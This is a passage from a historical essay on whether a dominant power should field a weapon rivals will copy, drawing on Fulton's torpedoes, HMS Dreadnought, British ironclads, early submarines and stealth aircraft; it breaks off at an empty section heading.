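# Should a leading state field a weapon that its rivals will later acquire?

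## The decision and the ways a weapon spreads

A state that leads its rivals in military power can sometimes build a weapon that helps it at first but helps weaker states more once they have it too. States have had to choose whether to field such weapons in the cases of submarines, nuclear weapons, software attacks and drones. An early case began in 1804, when the American inventor Robert Fulton, who had already offered his ideas to France, came to London to sell Britain a way of sinking warships with a submerged charge of gunpowder, which he called a torpedo. His 1810 pamphlet, *Torpedo War, and Submarine Explosions*, describes a trial in October 1805 in which two rowing boats let the tide carry 180 pounds of powder under a 200-ton brig, which broke in half and sank. Britain had the strongest navy in the world, so it had the most to lose from a weapon that any state with boats and powder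 could make, and the admiral Earl St Vincent told Fulton that the prime minister was a fool to encourage it. But Fulton would still have known how to make the weapon if Britain had turned him away.

### From research to use

People use "deploy" for at least six different acts: researching a weapon, building it in secret, announcing it, fielding it, exporting it and using it in war. Outsiders learn something different from each. In *Selective Disclosure*, a study for a Washington defence institute, Mahnken (2020) dates a weapon programme by five events: its start, its public unveiling, the day the weapon becomes operational, its first use in combat, and the moment an adversary learns in detail how it works. The start and the unveiling coincide in an ordinary programme, because the budget is public, but they can be decades apart in a secret one.

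American stealth aircraft, which radar can barely detect, show that a weapon's disclosure, fielding and use in combat can be years apart. The trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported on the research in June 1975. Demonstrator aircraft flew against actual Soviet radars later in the decade, and the Secretary of Defense announced the technology in August 1980. The first stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, became operational in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until November 1988. It flew in Panama in 1989 and in large numbers over Iraq in 1991. Serbian missiles shot one down in 1999.

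A state's research reveals what interests it, and sometimes so does the effort to hide that research. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on nuclear fission for two years, and wrote to Stalin that those countries must be working on a bomb. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, his search of a university library near the front gave Soviet scientists their first clue.

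Building a weapon in secret reveals the least, if the secret holds, but it costs money. Mahnken estimates that secrecy made up perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the cost of the B-2 stealth bomber, a programme that ranked security above performance. Secrecy also lets a state find out whether a weapon works without revealing to others that it does. A stealthy surveillance aircraft codenamed Tacit Blue flew 135 missions between 1982 and 1985, never went into production, and stayed secret until 1996.

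States announce new weapons because a weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) takes this problem from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet device that would destroy all life fails to prevent a war because Moscow has not yet told the world about it. But some capabilities stop working once the adversary understands them, so announcing them to deter an adversary in peacetime can make them useless in war. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could replace it and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. *Article Review 145* (Holmes 2020), a review of that article, recommends showing what the weapon can do while hiding how it does it. The United States seems to have managed this with stealth in the 1980s, apparently by feeding Soviet spies false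 technical details. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth.

Fielding a weapon means putting it into service where others can learn of it. The F-117 only partly fits this definition, because for five years it was in service but not officially acknowledged. Most weapons are easier to observe, since crews train on them in the open, photographers take pictures of them, and neighbours' radars track them. Exporting a weapon reveals more, because it puts working examples in foreign hands. Using it in war reveals still more, because everyone can watch it perform and pieces of it are usually left on the ground. In 1986 Caspar Weinberger, then Secretary of Defense, kept the F-117 out of the American raid on Libya because he did not want to reveal it.

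Mahnken judges that, in general, unless their spies succeed, adversaries can respond decisively only some time after a weapon enters service, and most likely after its owner has used it or lost one. This applies to countermeasures, which require detailed knowledge of the weapon. A rival can start developing its own version with much less information.

### The channels of spread

A weapon spreads, or proliferates, when other states or groups acquire the capability. At a minimum, a rival needs to know that the weapon can be built. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is "already some fifty per cent of his way" to it. He concluded that the one secret about the atomic bomb the United States might have kept was that it could be built, and that using the bomb gave this secret to the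 whole world. Scientists who had worked on the bomb made the same point in a statement that appears in Time's *International Heads Up*. The fifty per cent is a figure of speech, and Wiener was attacking the official secrecy of the McCarthy years, so he had a reason to press the point hard. His further claim, that scientists anywhere in the world could then finish the job in a few years, has held up less well, since most countries with good physicists never built a bomb, in many cases because they chose not to.

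A weapon can also spread when rivals observe and copy it. The Soviet Tu-160 bomber looks something like the American B-1, which the United States developed in public, and Mahnken reports that the B-1 influenced its design. Seeing a rival's weapon also changes what a government is willing to pay for. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) restates an old argument from the literature on arms races, that when one state fields or demonstrates a capability, its rivals feel pressure to match it. Generals who have wanted such a weapon for years can then cite the rival's when they ask for funding.

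A rival can learn more from a captured weapon than from photographs of it. An American D-21B reconnaissance drone came down on Soviet territory in late 1969, and Moscow reportedly studied it. From the 1970s the US Air Force acquired Soviet fighters and flew them against its own pilots in training. After 1999 Serbia put pieces of the F-117 in a Belgrade museum and reportedly gave others to Russia. This route can be slow, as the F-117 had been in service for almost sixteen years by then.

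Rivals can steal a weapon's secrets before it is fielded. In 1981 the FBI discovered that a Hughes engineer had sold the Soviets information about the B-2's radar, eight years before the bomber first flew. The Federation of American Scientists' *Government Secrecy and Censorship* recounts that Soviet agents inside the wartime atomic project kept Stalin informed of it up to the first test. Theft can also help a rival counter a capability instead of copying it. Green and Long describe how the United States could track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s until a spy ring told Moscow, after which the United States took years to regain part of the ability. Theft spreads exploits, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, even faster because the thief gets the working weapon.

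An inventor or company with a weapon to sell does not share the leading state's interest in keeping it scarce. Fulton wanted £10,000 merely for coming to England and £100,000 for his torpedoes, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Catamaran Expeditions* (1944). When neither France nor Britain adopted them, he took them to the US Congress. The leading state can buy the supplier out, but it then has to keep paying, and someone else may have had the same idea.

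Precedent is the only way a weapon spreads without passing on technical knowledge. When a respected state uses a weapon that others had thought shameful, it becomes harder to condemn the next state that does so. Fulton's contemporaries thought his weapon shameful. The site Weapons and Warfare quotes a British admiral who said it was rejected less because it failed than because of the "Baseness & Cowardice" of that kind of war. Similar objections to gas gave way in the First World War. British chemists already knew about chlorine when Germany released it at Ypres in April 1915. Britain condemned that attack, then released chlorine itself at Loos in September.

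A leader that does not field a weapon closes some of these channels but leaves others open. Spies can still steal the design from a secret laboratory, and an inventor can sell a weapon that no navy has bought. But rivals cannot photograph, salvage or cite as a precedent a weapon that never left its hangar. Holding back may not stop rivals from learning that the weapon is possible, since a single public test or a leak to a magazine shows this about as well as a full squadron does.

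### Two meanings of "inevitable"

In arguments about new weapons, somebody usually calls their spread inevitable, which can mean two things. One is that rivals will eventually have the weapon whatever the leader does, because the laws of nature are open to everyone and their own laboratories would develop it. The other is that rivals will have it because the leader showed the way. The two claims are easy to confuse because the rival ends up armed in both cases, but they support opposite decisions. If rivals would get the weapon anyway, a leader that holds back gives up its advantage and prevents nothing. If they would get it only by following the leader, then fielding the weapon creates a threat that the leader has to meet, and restraint would keep the weapon out of its rivals' hands.

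Wiener wrote that the spread of any scientific secret is "merely a matter of time", but within a few pages he also wrote that one secret about the bomb might have been kept. These claims are consistent only if the question is when a secret spreads. His remark that a decade is a long time in this contest seems the most useful thing he said on the subject. Some rival will probably acquire the weapon eventually, but the leading state's conduct changes the date, perhaps by a few months and perhaps by many years.

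Nobody can observe when a rival would have developed a weapon if the leading state had not fielded it. American intelligence concluded in 1984 that the Soviet Union had run no stealth programme in the 1970s, and that if one had since begun, it would probably not produce a deployed aircraft until the 1990s, because a new Soviet system took about a decade. This is decent evidence that the Soviets were behind, but it does not show when they would have started if no American stealth aircraft had flown. People who want to field a weapon tend to guess that rivals were about to build it anyway, and people who oppose it tend to guess that they were not.

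A rival may acquire one example of a weapon long before it has the crews, factories and doctrine to make much difference with it. *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of how electricity changed armed forces, does not count a military that has bought a single dynamo as having adopted electricity. Adopting a weapon takes money and organisational flexibility, which together make up a state's adoption capacity. A rival that lacks them can possess a weapon for years without changing the military balance.

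### Terms for weighing the choice

Suppose a state fields a weapon this year, and its rival acquires the same weapon in six years but would have needed ten working alone. The *lead* is the period in which only the first state has the weapon, here six years. The *acceleration* is how much sooner the rival gets the weapon because the leader fielded it, here four years. A leader with a long lead can still harm itself if fielding the weapon also brings a world it likes less many years closer.

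A leader is worse off after a weapon spreads if its *balance after spread* is negative. This balance is the leader's yearly net gain or loss once both sides have the weapon, compared with neither having it. Nearly every weapon would look disappointing if the comparison were instead with the years when the leader had it alone. Cheap drones in Ukraine are a recent example of how a weapon's effects change as it spreads. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites US Army and French studies in which the drones first helped the weaker side against a larger opponent, an advantage that eroded once both armies had them, while cheap attacks began to force expensive defences.

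The *readiness gap* is how long a leader that held back would need to catch up if a rival fielded the capability first. The F-117 stealth aircraft gives a rough idea of its length. The Air Force launched the programme to build it in November 1978, after the demonstrators had begun flying, and had an operational aircraft in October 1983. A state that had stopped at a successful demonstrator would therefore have been nearly five years from a usable force, even with a fast programme. Shelving a finished design does not remove the gap either. Wiener thought that rifles store fairly well, tanks poorly, and battleships and submarines not at all, since a weapon's worth depends on what it has to face at the time. Holmes adds that a weapon nobody has practised with under realistic conditions is likely to underperform and may not work at all.

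The *offence–defence balance* describes whether a given effort achieves more in attack or in defence. Scholars have defined it as the ease of taking territory, as a property of the weapons themselves, or as the ratio between what an attacker and a defender must spend. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, includes everything that helps an attacker win except the size of the forces, so geography and doctrine count too. In its mathematical model, states do best when defence has a strong advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because they then arm heavily and fight long wars. The model's two states are identical, so it cannot show which of two unequal states a new weapon favours. That depends on what each has to lose, since a weapon that makes attack easier can be bad for a state with a lot to defend and good for one with little.

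Supporters of fielding first argue that rivals will get the weapon anyway, so the leading state should field it and use its years of advantage to prepare for when they catch up. Supporters of waiting argue that the strongest state has the most to lose from a weapon that helps the weak, so it should keep the weapon nearly ready but not field it unless a rival does so first. Supporters of negotiated limits argue that a leader can get the most for its advantage by giving it up early in exchange for restrictions that also bind its rivals.

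## The case for fielding first

The case for fielding first is strongest when rivals are close behind. Suppose a rival needs four years to develop a weapon alone and three if it can copy the leader. A leader that fields the weapon now is its only owner for three years. Holding back would delay the rival's weapon by one year, but the rival might then have it first.

The lead may also be worth more than its length suggests. Crews who operate a weapon find faults that its designers missed, so the first state to field it can also correct it first. Rivals who see how far behind they are may decide that catching up would cost too much. While rivals copy the first version, the leader can build a better one and stay ahead, even if it never has any version to itself for long. The first owner also has the most influence over the standards and rules for a new weapon, since for a while nobody else knows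 much about it.

The British battleship HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in 1906, is the classic test of these arguments because it made older battleships obsolete when Britain had the world's largest fleet of them.

### The ship

In 1900 a typical battleship carried four 12-inch guns and an assortment of smaller ones, and its piston engines gave it a speed of 15 to 18 knots. According to 1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopedia of the First World War, such engines could not run at full speed for long without risking a breakdown. The mix of guns also made aiming harder, because gunners corrected their aim by watching where their shells splashed, and at long range they could not tell the splashes of different-sized shells apart. Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns, and its only other guns were light ones for use against torpedo boats. It could fire eight heavy guns to one side, while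 its contemporaries could fire four. It was also the first battleship with steam turbines, which let it sustain almost 21 knots, so its captain could usually decide whether to fight and at what range.

Portsmouth dockyard began work on HMS Dreadnought in October 1905, launched it in February 1906 and finished it that December. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the First Sea Lord and professional head of the navy, had insisted on 366 days. The naval historian Matthew Wright (2021) puts the real time at about 14 months, still extraordinary when two years was normal. The dockyard saved time partly by taking guns and turrets from other ships' orders. Angus Ross (2010), in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, reports that Sir William White, a former head of warship design, complained that this disrupted other work and that nobody could repeat the schedule.

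Since 1889 Britain had aimed to have a fleet larger than the next two combined, which the Churchill Archives Centre calls the "Two-Power" standard. That fleet consisted of older battleships, and any that met Dreadnought would have had four heavy guns against eight and been too slow to escape. Every navy's older battleships lost much of their value, and Britain had the most. Germany had already passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build 38 battleships. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, at first welcomed Dreadnought as a chance to start level with Britain.

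### Why Fisher went ahead

Fisher deliberately never explained himself, so historians have had to reconstruct his reasons. Foreign navies were plainly considering similar ships. In 1903 the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a sketch of a battleship with twelve 12-inch guns, and an American lieutenant, Homer Poundstone, proposed one with twelve 11-inch guns. Japan began building the *Satsuma* five months before Britain began *Dreadnought*, and planned to give it twelve 12-inch guns, but ran short and fitted four. American designers started on an all-big-gun ship in 1904, and its construction lasted from December 1906 to early 1910. If Britain had waited, another navy would probably have had such a ship by about 1910.

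But these rivals came close to Dreadnought in only some respects. The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship* points out that neither the American nor the Japanese ship had turbines, and that the American one was roughly an existing hull with its guns rearranged. It could lead a squadron of older battleships without seeming out of place. If the United States had introduced the first all-big-gun ship, the world might therefore have treated it as an improvement on the old type, and Britain's older ships would have lost their value more slowly.

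Fisher also trusted British yards to build faster and more cheaply than anyone else's. Ross thinks Fisher hurried the first ship partly to show rivals this, hoping they would hesitate over their own programmes. The government also wanted savings, and using one size of heavy gun meant buying and storing one kind of ammunition.

The Kiel Canal, which let German warships pass between the Baltic and the North Sea without sailing round Denmark, was too small for ships of Dreadnought's size. Fisher (1919), in *Memories*, reprints a 1907 letter in which he told King Edward VII that the ship had "paralysed" Germany, which had started no battleship or large cruiser for eighteen months. Germany would have to spend £12.5 million on widening the canal and dredging its harbours. The dredging would also give Britain's devalued older battleships a new use, because they could then get close to the German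 coast, where the water had been too shallow for them.

The argument is clever, but Fisher made it after the event. In the letter he credits the whole effect to Providence, which suggests that he had not planned it. His memoir is also unreliable on numbers. In it he claims that Britain had seven dreadnoughts, as all ships of the new type were soon called, "ready for battle" in May 1907, when only one was complete.

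### The race with Germany

Germany hesitated before following, and its yards began four battleships of the new type between June and August 1907. The first, the *Nassau*, was complete in October 1909, so Britain's lead, counted from *Dreadnought*'s completion, was a little under three years. The dates below come from the appendix to Lawrence Sondhaus's *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, except those for the American ship, which come from 1914-1918-online.

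| Ship | Construction began | Completed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought (Britain) | October 1905 | December 1906 | 14 |
| Bellerophon (Britain) | December 1906 | February 1909 | 26 |
| South Carolina (United States) | December 1906 | early 1910 | about 38 |
| Rheinland (Germany) | June 1907 | April 1910 | 34 |
| Nassau (Germany) | July 1907 | October 1909 | 27 |

Britain did not repeat *Dreadnought*'s short building time. Its next battleship took almost as long to build as the *Nassau*, so the British advantage in building speed that Fisher had counted on was small at this stage.

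Britain then slowed down as Germany sped up. A Liberal government that wanted to spend more on social programmes ordered three capital ships (battleships and the fast, lightly armoured battlecruisers) in each of two years, then two for 1908–9. In early 1908 the German parliament raised Germany's rate from three capital ships a year to four. By July the British government was forecasting twelve British ships to nine German ones by 1911, according to *The Rival Fleets* (1908), a press cable from London. By the end of 1908 Britain had ten built or under construction, and Germany had nine under construction.

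The result was the naval scare of 1909. The Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the German ambassador that Germany might have 17 or even 21 capital ships by 1912. Conservatives campaigned under the slogan "we want eight, and we won't wait". Tirpitz put the figure at 13, which proved about right, but few in Britain believed him. Parliament authorised eight ships for 1909–10, Australia and New Zealand paid for one each, and Germany ordered four that year. These orders settled the race in practice. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 29 battleships and battlecruisers of the new kind and Germany had 17, according to 1914-1918-online.

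### Whether Fisher threw away Britain's advantage

Fisher's critics charged that he had wiped out a commanding lead and let Germany start again from nothing. David Lloyd George made a version of this charge in a speech in July 1908, according to a cabled summary in the Otago Daily Times (*Universal Peace*, 1908). He said that Britain had overwhelming superiority at sea and had introduced Dreadnoughts although it did not need them and "nobody else was building them". The last point was wrong, given the *Satsuma* and the American designs. Lloyd George also had a reason to press the case, since as Chancellor of the Exchequer he had to find the money. In his budget speech of 29 April 1909, he told the Commons that two Dreadnoughts cost nearly a penny on the income tax in each of two years (Hansard).

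The simplest reply is that Britain never lost its lead. Its 29 ships to Germany's 17 gave it a margin of about 70 per cent, slightly above the 60 per cent that the Admiralty adopted as its standard in 1909. That standard was lower than the old one, which had measured Britain against two rivals at once, but Germany had committed itself to a large fleet before Dreadnought existed, so Britain would probably have had to lower its standard anyway. By Sondhaus's figures, British naval spending initially fell, from £38.5 million in the last Conservative budget to £34.3 million in 1907–8, and passed £40 million only in the plans for 1910–11. The race strained Germany too, where the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, resigned in July 1909 after parliament rejected the taxes he wanted to help pay for it.

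The contribution of being first is harder to judge. If Fisher hoped to deter Germany, he got a pause of about a year and a half, after which Germany built faster than before. The navy did learn from operating the ship. Gun trials in December 1906 showed that the plan for clearing the light deck guns out of the way of the big guns' blast was impractical, and the navy moved several of them. But the three-year lead passed without a war. Fisher wanted to use it and privately urged the king to seize the German fleet in harbour without warning, as Nelson had attacked the Danes at Copenhagen, but nobody in authority agreed. Few governments would use a lead in this way, and those that will not do so gain much less from it than its size in ships would suggest.

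Britain set the standard by which everyone afterwards measured navies, but this worked against it because the standard excluded older battleships, where its lead was greatest. By 1909 the British press held that "only dreadnoughts count". That November, Tirpitz suggested that Britain's many older battleships should count towards its superiority, but Sondhaus doubts that British opinion would have accepted this.

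Arthur Marder, whose history of the period appeared from 1961, broadly held that Fisher foresaw the German threat and built Dreadnought to meet it. Historians have since moved away from this view. Jon Sumida, Charles Fairbanks and Nicholas Lambert, among others, argue that Fisher was mainly looking for a cheaper way to defend the empire, and preferred submarines and battlecruisers to battleships of any kind. Ross builds on this and treats Dreadnought as a demonstration of turbines and uniform guns, which Fisher meant as a step toward the battlecruiser.

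Historians still disagree about whether Admiral Fisher should have built HMS *Dreadnought*. John Brooks, in *Dreadnought: Blunder, or Stroke of Genius?* (2007), stresses that the ship broke with the Admiralty's usual policy of letting others innovate and then outbuilding them. In Ross's summary, Brooks holds that one more improved battleship of the old type would have kept Britain safe and delayed the race. Ross objects that such a ship would have been inferior in almost everything except perhaps cost, and that the navy would have learned nothing from it. He concedes that Britain was far enough ahead in 1905 to have stopped building battleships for a time, if politicians and the public had allowed it.

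Brooks's argument seems stronger in the case of Germany. Britain was ahead in 1914 because it outbuilt Germany after 1909, and it could have done that after letting another navy go first. The best argument for Fisher's side is that if a rival had surprised Britain with the new type of ship, British yards and crews would have had no experience with it. How much that would have mattered depends on who the rival was.

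### What the case needs

Fielding first is worthwhile only if the rival that matters is already close to having the weapon. In 1905 the clearest foreign plans for similar ships were American, Italian and Japanese, and Japan was Britain's ally. Marder believed that Germany had similar plans, while Fairbanks gave foreign competition almost no weight. If Marder was right, Dreadnought brought the German ships forward by perhaps a year or two. If Germany would otherwise have waited to see how the American ships performed, Dreadnought brought them forward by more than that, and Britain gave up more for its three-year lead.

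The leader also needs to be able to produce the weapon faster than its rivals and be willing to pay for it. Five of the six battleships in Britain's 1909 programme took 24 to 26 months to build, while the German *Oldenburg* took 38. British industry could also make enough heavy guns for about eight ships a year, twice the German building rate. Yet this capacity had been of little use in 1908, when the government was ordering two ships a year and the lead was down to one ship. Capacity also shrinks without steady orders, which Ross gives as one reason Fisher could not simply have paused.

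Finally, the leader needs a next step that its own institutions will accept. Fisher's next step was the battlecruiser, and the 1905–6 budget paid for three alongside Dreadnought. But in January 1906 a committee he had filled with his supporters recommended that the next ships all be Dreadnought-type battleships. Dreadnought was complete by the end of that year, but the first battlecruiser was not ready for trials until the autumn of 1908, so for two years the navy had to order ships with only the battleship to judge by. By then it had begun seven battleships of the kind Fisher had hoped to replace.

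## The case for holding back and following

For much of the nineteenth century, before it built HMS *Dreadnought*, the Royal Navy let other navies introduce new kinds of warship and then outbuilt them. The strongest navy has the most to lose when a new type makes older ships obsolete. If it waits, its fleet keeps its full value until a rival builds the new type. It then has to catch up, but with more money and shipyards than the rival, it expects to be behind only briefly.

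### St Vincent, Pitt and Fulton

Earl St Vincent gave the best-known version of this view when he told Robert Fulton that William Pitt, the prime minister, was "the greatest fool that ever existed" for encouraging a way of fighting that a dominant navy had no use for and that could end its dominance. The quotation comes from a footnote in Fulton's pamphlet, and Fulton may have influenced the wording, since a British admiral's alarm helped promote torpedoes.

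Later writers have also changed the date of the remark. History Today's *The Torpedo* puts it in 1804. Admiral Sir Edmund Fremantle, in his introduction to Fyfe's *Submarine Warfare* (1902), believed that St Vincent was then First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy. But St Vincent left that office in 1804, and in the footnote Fulton tells him about the trial of October 1805. The U.S. Naval Institute places the conversation under Lord Grenville's government, which took office in 1806 after Pitt's death.

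Pitt had heard the objection from Fulton himself, who told him in July 1804 that the invention would destroy the existing system of naval war. Pitt replied that the invention in its present state would help whoever commanded the sea and do nothing for weaker navies. British ships could bring rowing boats close enough to French harbours to release torpedoes, and the French could not do the same to Britain. Fulton agreed that this would hold until somebody introduced submarines, which he thought would take years. Pitt also faced an urgent threat of invasion. Napoleon had 120,000 men on the Channel coast, and the British navy had failed to destroy the boats that would carry them to England.

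The government also wanted to keep Fulton away from the French. Parsons (1922), in *Robert Fulton and the Submarine*, concludes from Fulton's papers that Britain invited him because the submarine he had built in France alarmed the Admiralty. Fulton's contract promised him £40,000 if a commission judged his system workable but imprudent to introduce into naval warfare. He had proposed a seagoing submarine and torpedoes, but the experts who examined his plans in 1804 rejected the submarine and recommended trying only the torpedo. Fulton told Pitt in 1805 that Britain would be unwise to introduce submarines, which he had designed to help weaker navies attack stronger ones.

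The British navy attacked the French invasion boats at Boulogne with torpedoes in 1804 and 1805 and did little damage. In the largest raid, in October 1804, the torpedoes destroyed one small vessel and killed 21 of its crew. The French learned to post a small boat ahead of each gunboat to fend off anything drifting towards it, and later to moor with two anchors, whose cables caught the torpedoes. Sir Evan Nepean, a former secretary to the Admiralty, complained that the enemy would sooner or later retaliate in kind, and that Britain could then no longer rely on its naval strength. After the victory at Trafalgar in October 1805, Britain needed torpedoes much less, and Grenville would not use a weapon that others could so easily turn against Britain. Fulton asked for £60,000 and a pension in return for silence, and threatened to take his system to France. The arbitrators did not think his silence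 was worth buying, and he left with the £15,000 he had already received.

Britain gave up very little by refusing Fulton, because his torpedoes did not yet work in battle. He published the design four years later, and no navy used it to overturn British command of the sea during the rest of the century. The episode shows what St Vincent and Nepean feared, but it is poor evidence that holding back delayed anything.

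### Dundonald's sulphur smoke

Britain also turned down a weapon that its own experts expected to work. In 1811 Thomas Cochrane, a naval officer, saw sulphur kilns in Sicily and noticed how the fumes affected people downwind. The next year he proposed taking French harbour forts by burning sulphur and charcoal upwind of them to kill the defenders or drive them out. The Prince Regent referred the plan to a secret committee under the Duke of York. By Cochrane's later account, its members called the method irresistible but warned that it would endanger Britain's colonies if it became known. Cochrane promised to keep it secret, and did so even after the navy dismissed him and he went abroad to command the fleets of Chile, Brazil and Greece.

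Dundonald raised the plan again in 1846, and the three officers who examined it recommended using ordinary smoke to hide ships and keeping the sulphur secret. They accepted that the sulphur might be as destructive as he said, but thought that Britain could not keep such a weapon to itself, because the first use would show everyone the principle and the method. They also thought it contrary to civilised warfare, so it is hard to tell how much the fear of copying mattered by itself. During the Crimean War Dundonald offered to use the weapon on the Russian fortress of Sebastopol, but another committee turned him down in 1854. Lord Palmerston, by then prime minister, was willing to let him try in August 1855, but the city fell a month later.

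The officers' worry about copying was reasonable because the weapon was simple. Any state with sulphur, fuel and a favourable wind could have used it, so Britain's industry would not have helped Britain stay ahead after the first attack. Britain also lost almost nothing by keeping quiet, since no rival seems to have been working on the idea.

### Ironclads

The French navy moved first with ironclads, and Britain had to follow. Sir Baldwin Walker, the Surveyor of the Navy, was responsible for designing and building Britain's warships. In 1858 he set out the official rule, which is reprinted in Breemer's *The Great Race* (2011). Walker wrote that a country with so large a navy had no interest in any important change that would force it to build a new class of expensive ships, until a foreign power built formidable ships that required similar ones to face them. Changing then became "a matter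 not only of expediency, but of absolute necessity". Breemer describes the navy's long-standing golden rule as "to follow and overtake rather than to initiate". Britain adopted guns that fired explosive shells in 1839, two years after France fitted them throughout its fleet. But Britain sometimes moved first, as in 1846, when it became the first country to put steam engines and screw propellers into battleships.

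Walker was responding to the French ship *Gloire*, a steam frigate with a wooden hull under four and a half inches of iron. A British officer, Lieutenant-Colonel Claremont, visited the dockyard at Toulon while the ship was under construction and watched the French fire guns at iron plates from twenty metres. Hollow shot turned to dust, solid shot broke, and cast-steel shot split the plates but did not go through. Walker at first called the ship an experiment and doubted that anything so heavy would be safe in rough seas. A few months later he said that Britain must build such ships "without a moment's delay".

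The naval historian Andrew Lambert, in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, argues that Britain's delay in ordering an ironclad was deliberate. Britain had designed one by March 1858, but did not want to start an arms race and expected to outbuild France if one began. France ordered its first three ironclads that month, and Britain ordered HMS *Warrior* fourteen months later, in May 1859. France's *Gloire* was in trials by mid-1860 and *Warrior* entered service in the summer of 1861, so for about a year France had a seagoing ironclad at sea and Britain had none.

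Britain got a better ship by waiting. *Warrior* displaced over 9,000 tons, nearly twice as much as *Gloire*, and carried heavier armament. Its hull was all iron, while *Gloire* had iron plates over timber, which rotted quickly behind them. French yards had used timber partly because they had it in stock. Lambert calls wooden-hulled ironclads a stopgap, and by going second Britain could begin with the type that lasted. It later built some wooden-hulled ironclads to use up half-finished wooden battleships. The navy had kept ordering wooden battleships after *Warrior* in case better guns made armour useless.

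Historians disagree about how much danger Britain was in while it caught up. In 1860 the French designer Dupuy de Lôme proposed building ten more seagoing ironclads within eighteen months. In January 1861 the naval members of the Board of Admiralty warned that France might control the Channel by the spring of 1862. Fuller, in *Seagoing purposes indispensable to the defence of this country*, thinks the warning was sincere and the British response badly matched to the threat. *Warrior* and the ships that followed it had to be able to sail anywhere in the empire, which made them large and slow to build, and the first of them had unarmoured ends. French ironclads had armour from end to end and only needed to fight close to home. Lambert thinks that Palmerston, prime minister again from 1859, never believed the French ships were a serious danger. In his account, Palmerston used the alarm to raise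 money and spent most of it on forts to protect the dockyards from the French ships and on activity outside Europe.

Both historians may be right, since admirals can fear something that a prime minister does not. Events favoured Palmerston. Napoleon III, the French emperor, had built his fleet mainly to push Britain into supporting his plans for Europe, but it failed. At the end of 1861 he gave up the power to raise extra money without consulting parliament, and the programme slowed. The ironclads that Dupuy de Lôme had wanted in eighteen months were not complete until 1865 to 1867. If France had kept to its timetable, Britain's year or so of delay could have been much more dangerous.

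### Submarines

According to *BR 3043*, the Royal Navy's official history of its submarines, French officers believed that British industry would always keep Britain ahead in surface ships, and hoped that submarines could change the balance. The early French boats were poor. The first, the *Gymnote*, ordered in 1886, was unarmed and hard to keep level under water. The *Gustave-Zédé*, launched in 1893, was a failure in almost every respect and needed years of alterations. The *Narval*, which began its trials in 1900, took at least fifteen minutes to dive and made its crew sick.

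Through the 1890s the Admiralty neither built nor experimented with submarines, and some MPs and newspapers accused it of letting Britain fall behind. George Goschen, the First Lord, defended the policy on 6 April 1900, after Captain Norton, an MP, mentioned that the Americans were said to have an efficient boat, the *Holland* (Hansard, 1900). He said that submarines, if they worked at all, were "essentially a weapon for maritime Powers on the defensive", and that such powers would naturally develop them. The Admiralty was studying how to meet a submarine attack, but he said building its own boats would not help because "one submarine boat cannot fight another". Five days later the United States Navy bought the *Holland* for 150,000 dollars.

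The Admiralty changed its mind before the end of the year. In December 1900 the government told the Commons only that it had noticed the additional French submarines and would make a statement with the next naval budget. That same month it ordered five *Holland*-type boats from the British firm Vickers. MPs learned of the order when the budget appeared on 1 March 1901. According to the budget, nobody could yet say what submarines would be worth in war, and trials with these boats would help the Admiralty find out. Some members complained that the Admiralty had refused for years to say anything about submarines and was now buying "quite a little fleet of them". They thought one or two would have been enough for experiments, and the House had not approved the money.

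Vickers began the first British boat in February 1901, launched it that October and began sea trials in April 1902. The American *Adder*, the first boat of the same design, was launched in July 1901 but began its trials some months after the British one. *BR 3043* concludes that Britain had "lost little in the race" and that the navy would probably not have got much further by paying for its own failed experiments. It cites reports that by 1906 the navy's newer submarines were equal to any foreign ones. This is the navy's judgement of itself, but the dates support it. Germany, for example, did not order its first submarine until 1905.

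The verdict leaves out some luck. When the Admiralty wanted a submarine, only one suitable design was for sale. It could hardly ask France for one, but the company that owned the rights to the American design was keen to sell and promised to pass on later improvements. Britain would have had a harder time catching up if the Americans had kept the *Holland* to themselves.

The historian Nicholas Lambert collected Admiralty and Cabinet papers that contradict the older view of the admirals of these years as conservatives who hated submarines. According to a summary by Menrva Books (2001), the Admiralty had been watching submarine development since the American Civil War, and even the officers who opposed building submarines had rational reasons at the time. The policy was "to do nothing to justify or encourage" other countries' submarines, and the Admiralty kept to it in public while placing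 its secret order. If Britain had built submarines openly in the 1890s, it would have endorsed a weapon it had good reason to discourage.

### Concealing and revealing

The modern version of this policy is to develop a weapon in secret and choose what to show. Green and Long's findings on when states reveal a capability are about protecting the capability itself. In 1900, however, the Admiralty was concealing its interest in submarines. The *Holland* design was on the market, so there was little technology to hide. A rival that learned of the British order would have learned mainly that the world's largest navy now took submarines seriously.

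A state that means to follow wants rivals to believe that they will gain nothing by going first, because it will soon overtake them. Secrecy makes this harder. Britain could show its strength in the 1860s without revealing any designs, since everyone could see its shipyards, and France eventually gave up the race. A state that relies on a hidden prototype has nothing so visible to show. If it says nothing, a rival may think that it is well ahead and press on. The American aircraft Tacit Blue, for example, could not discourage anyone from building something similar while it was secret. But if the state reveals its prototype, rivals learn that the weapon can be built.

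Legislators also find it hard to judge a policy that they cannot see. Hansard records that in March 1859 the First Lord, Sir John Pakington, refused to give the Commons Walker's letters on the state of the navy because they were confidential. He had read out extracts, but Sir Charles Napier, who had asked for the letters, replied that he did not want extracts. In December 1900, MPs attacked the Admiralty over a submarine policy that it had just abandoned.

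### When following is dangerous

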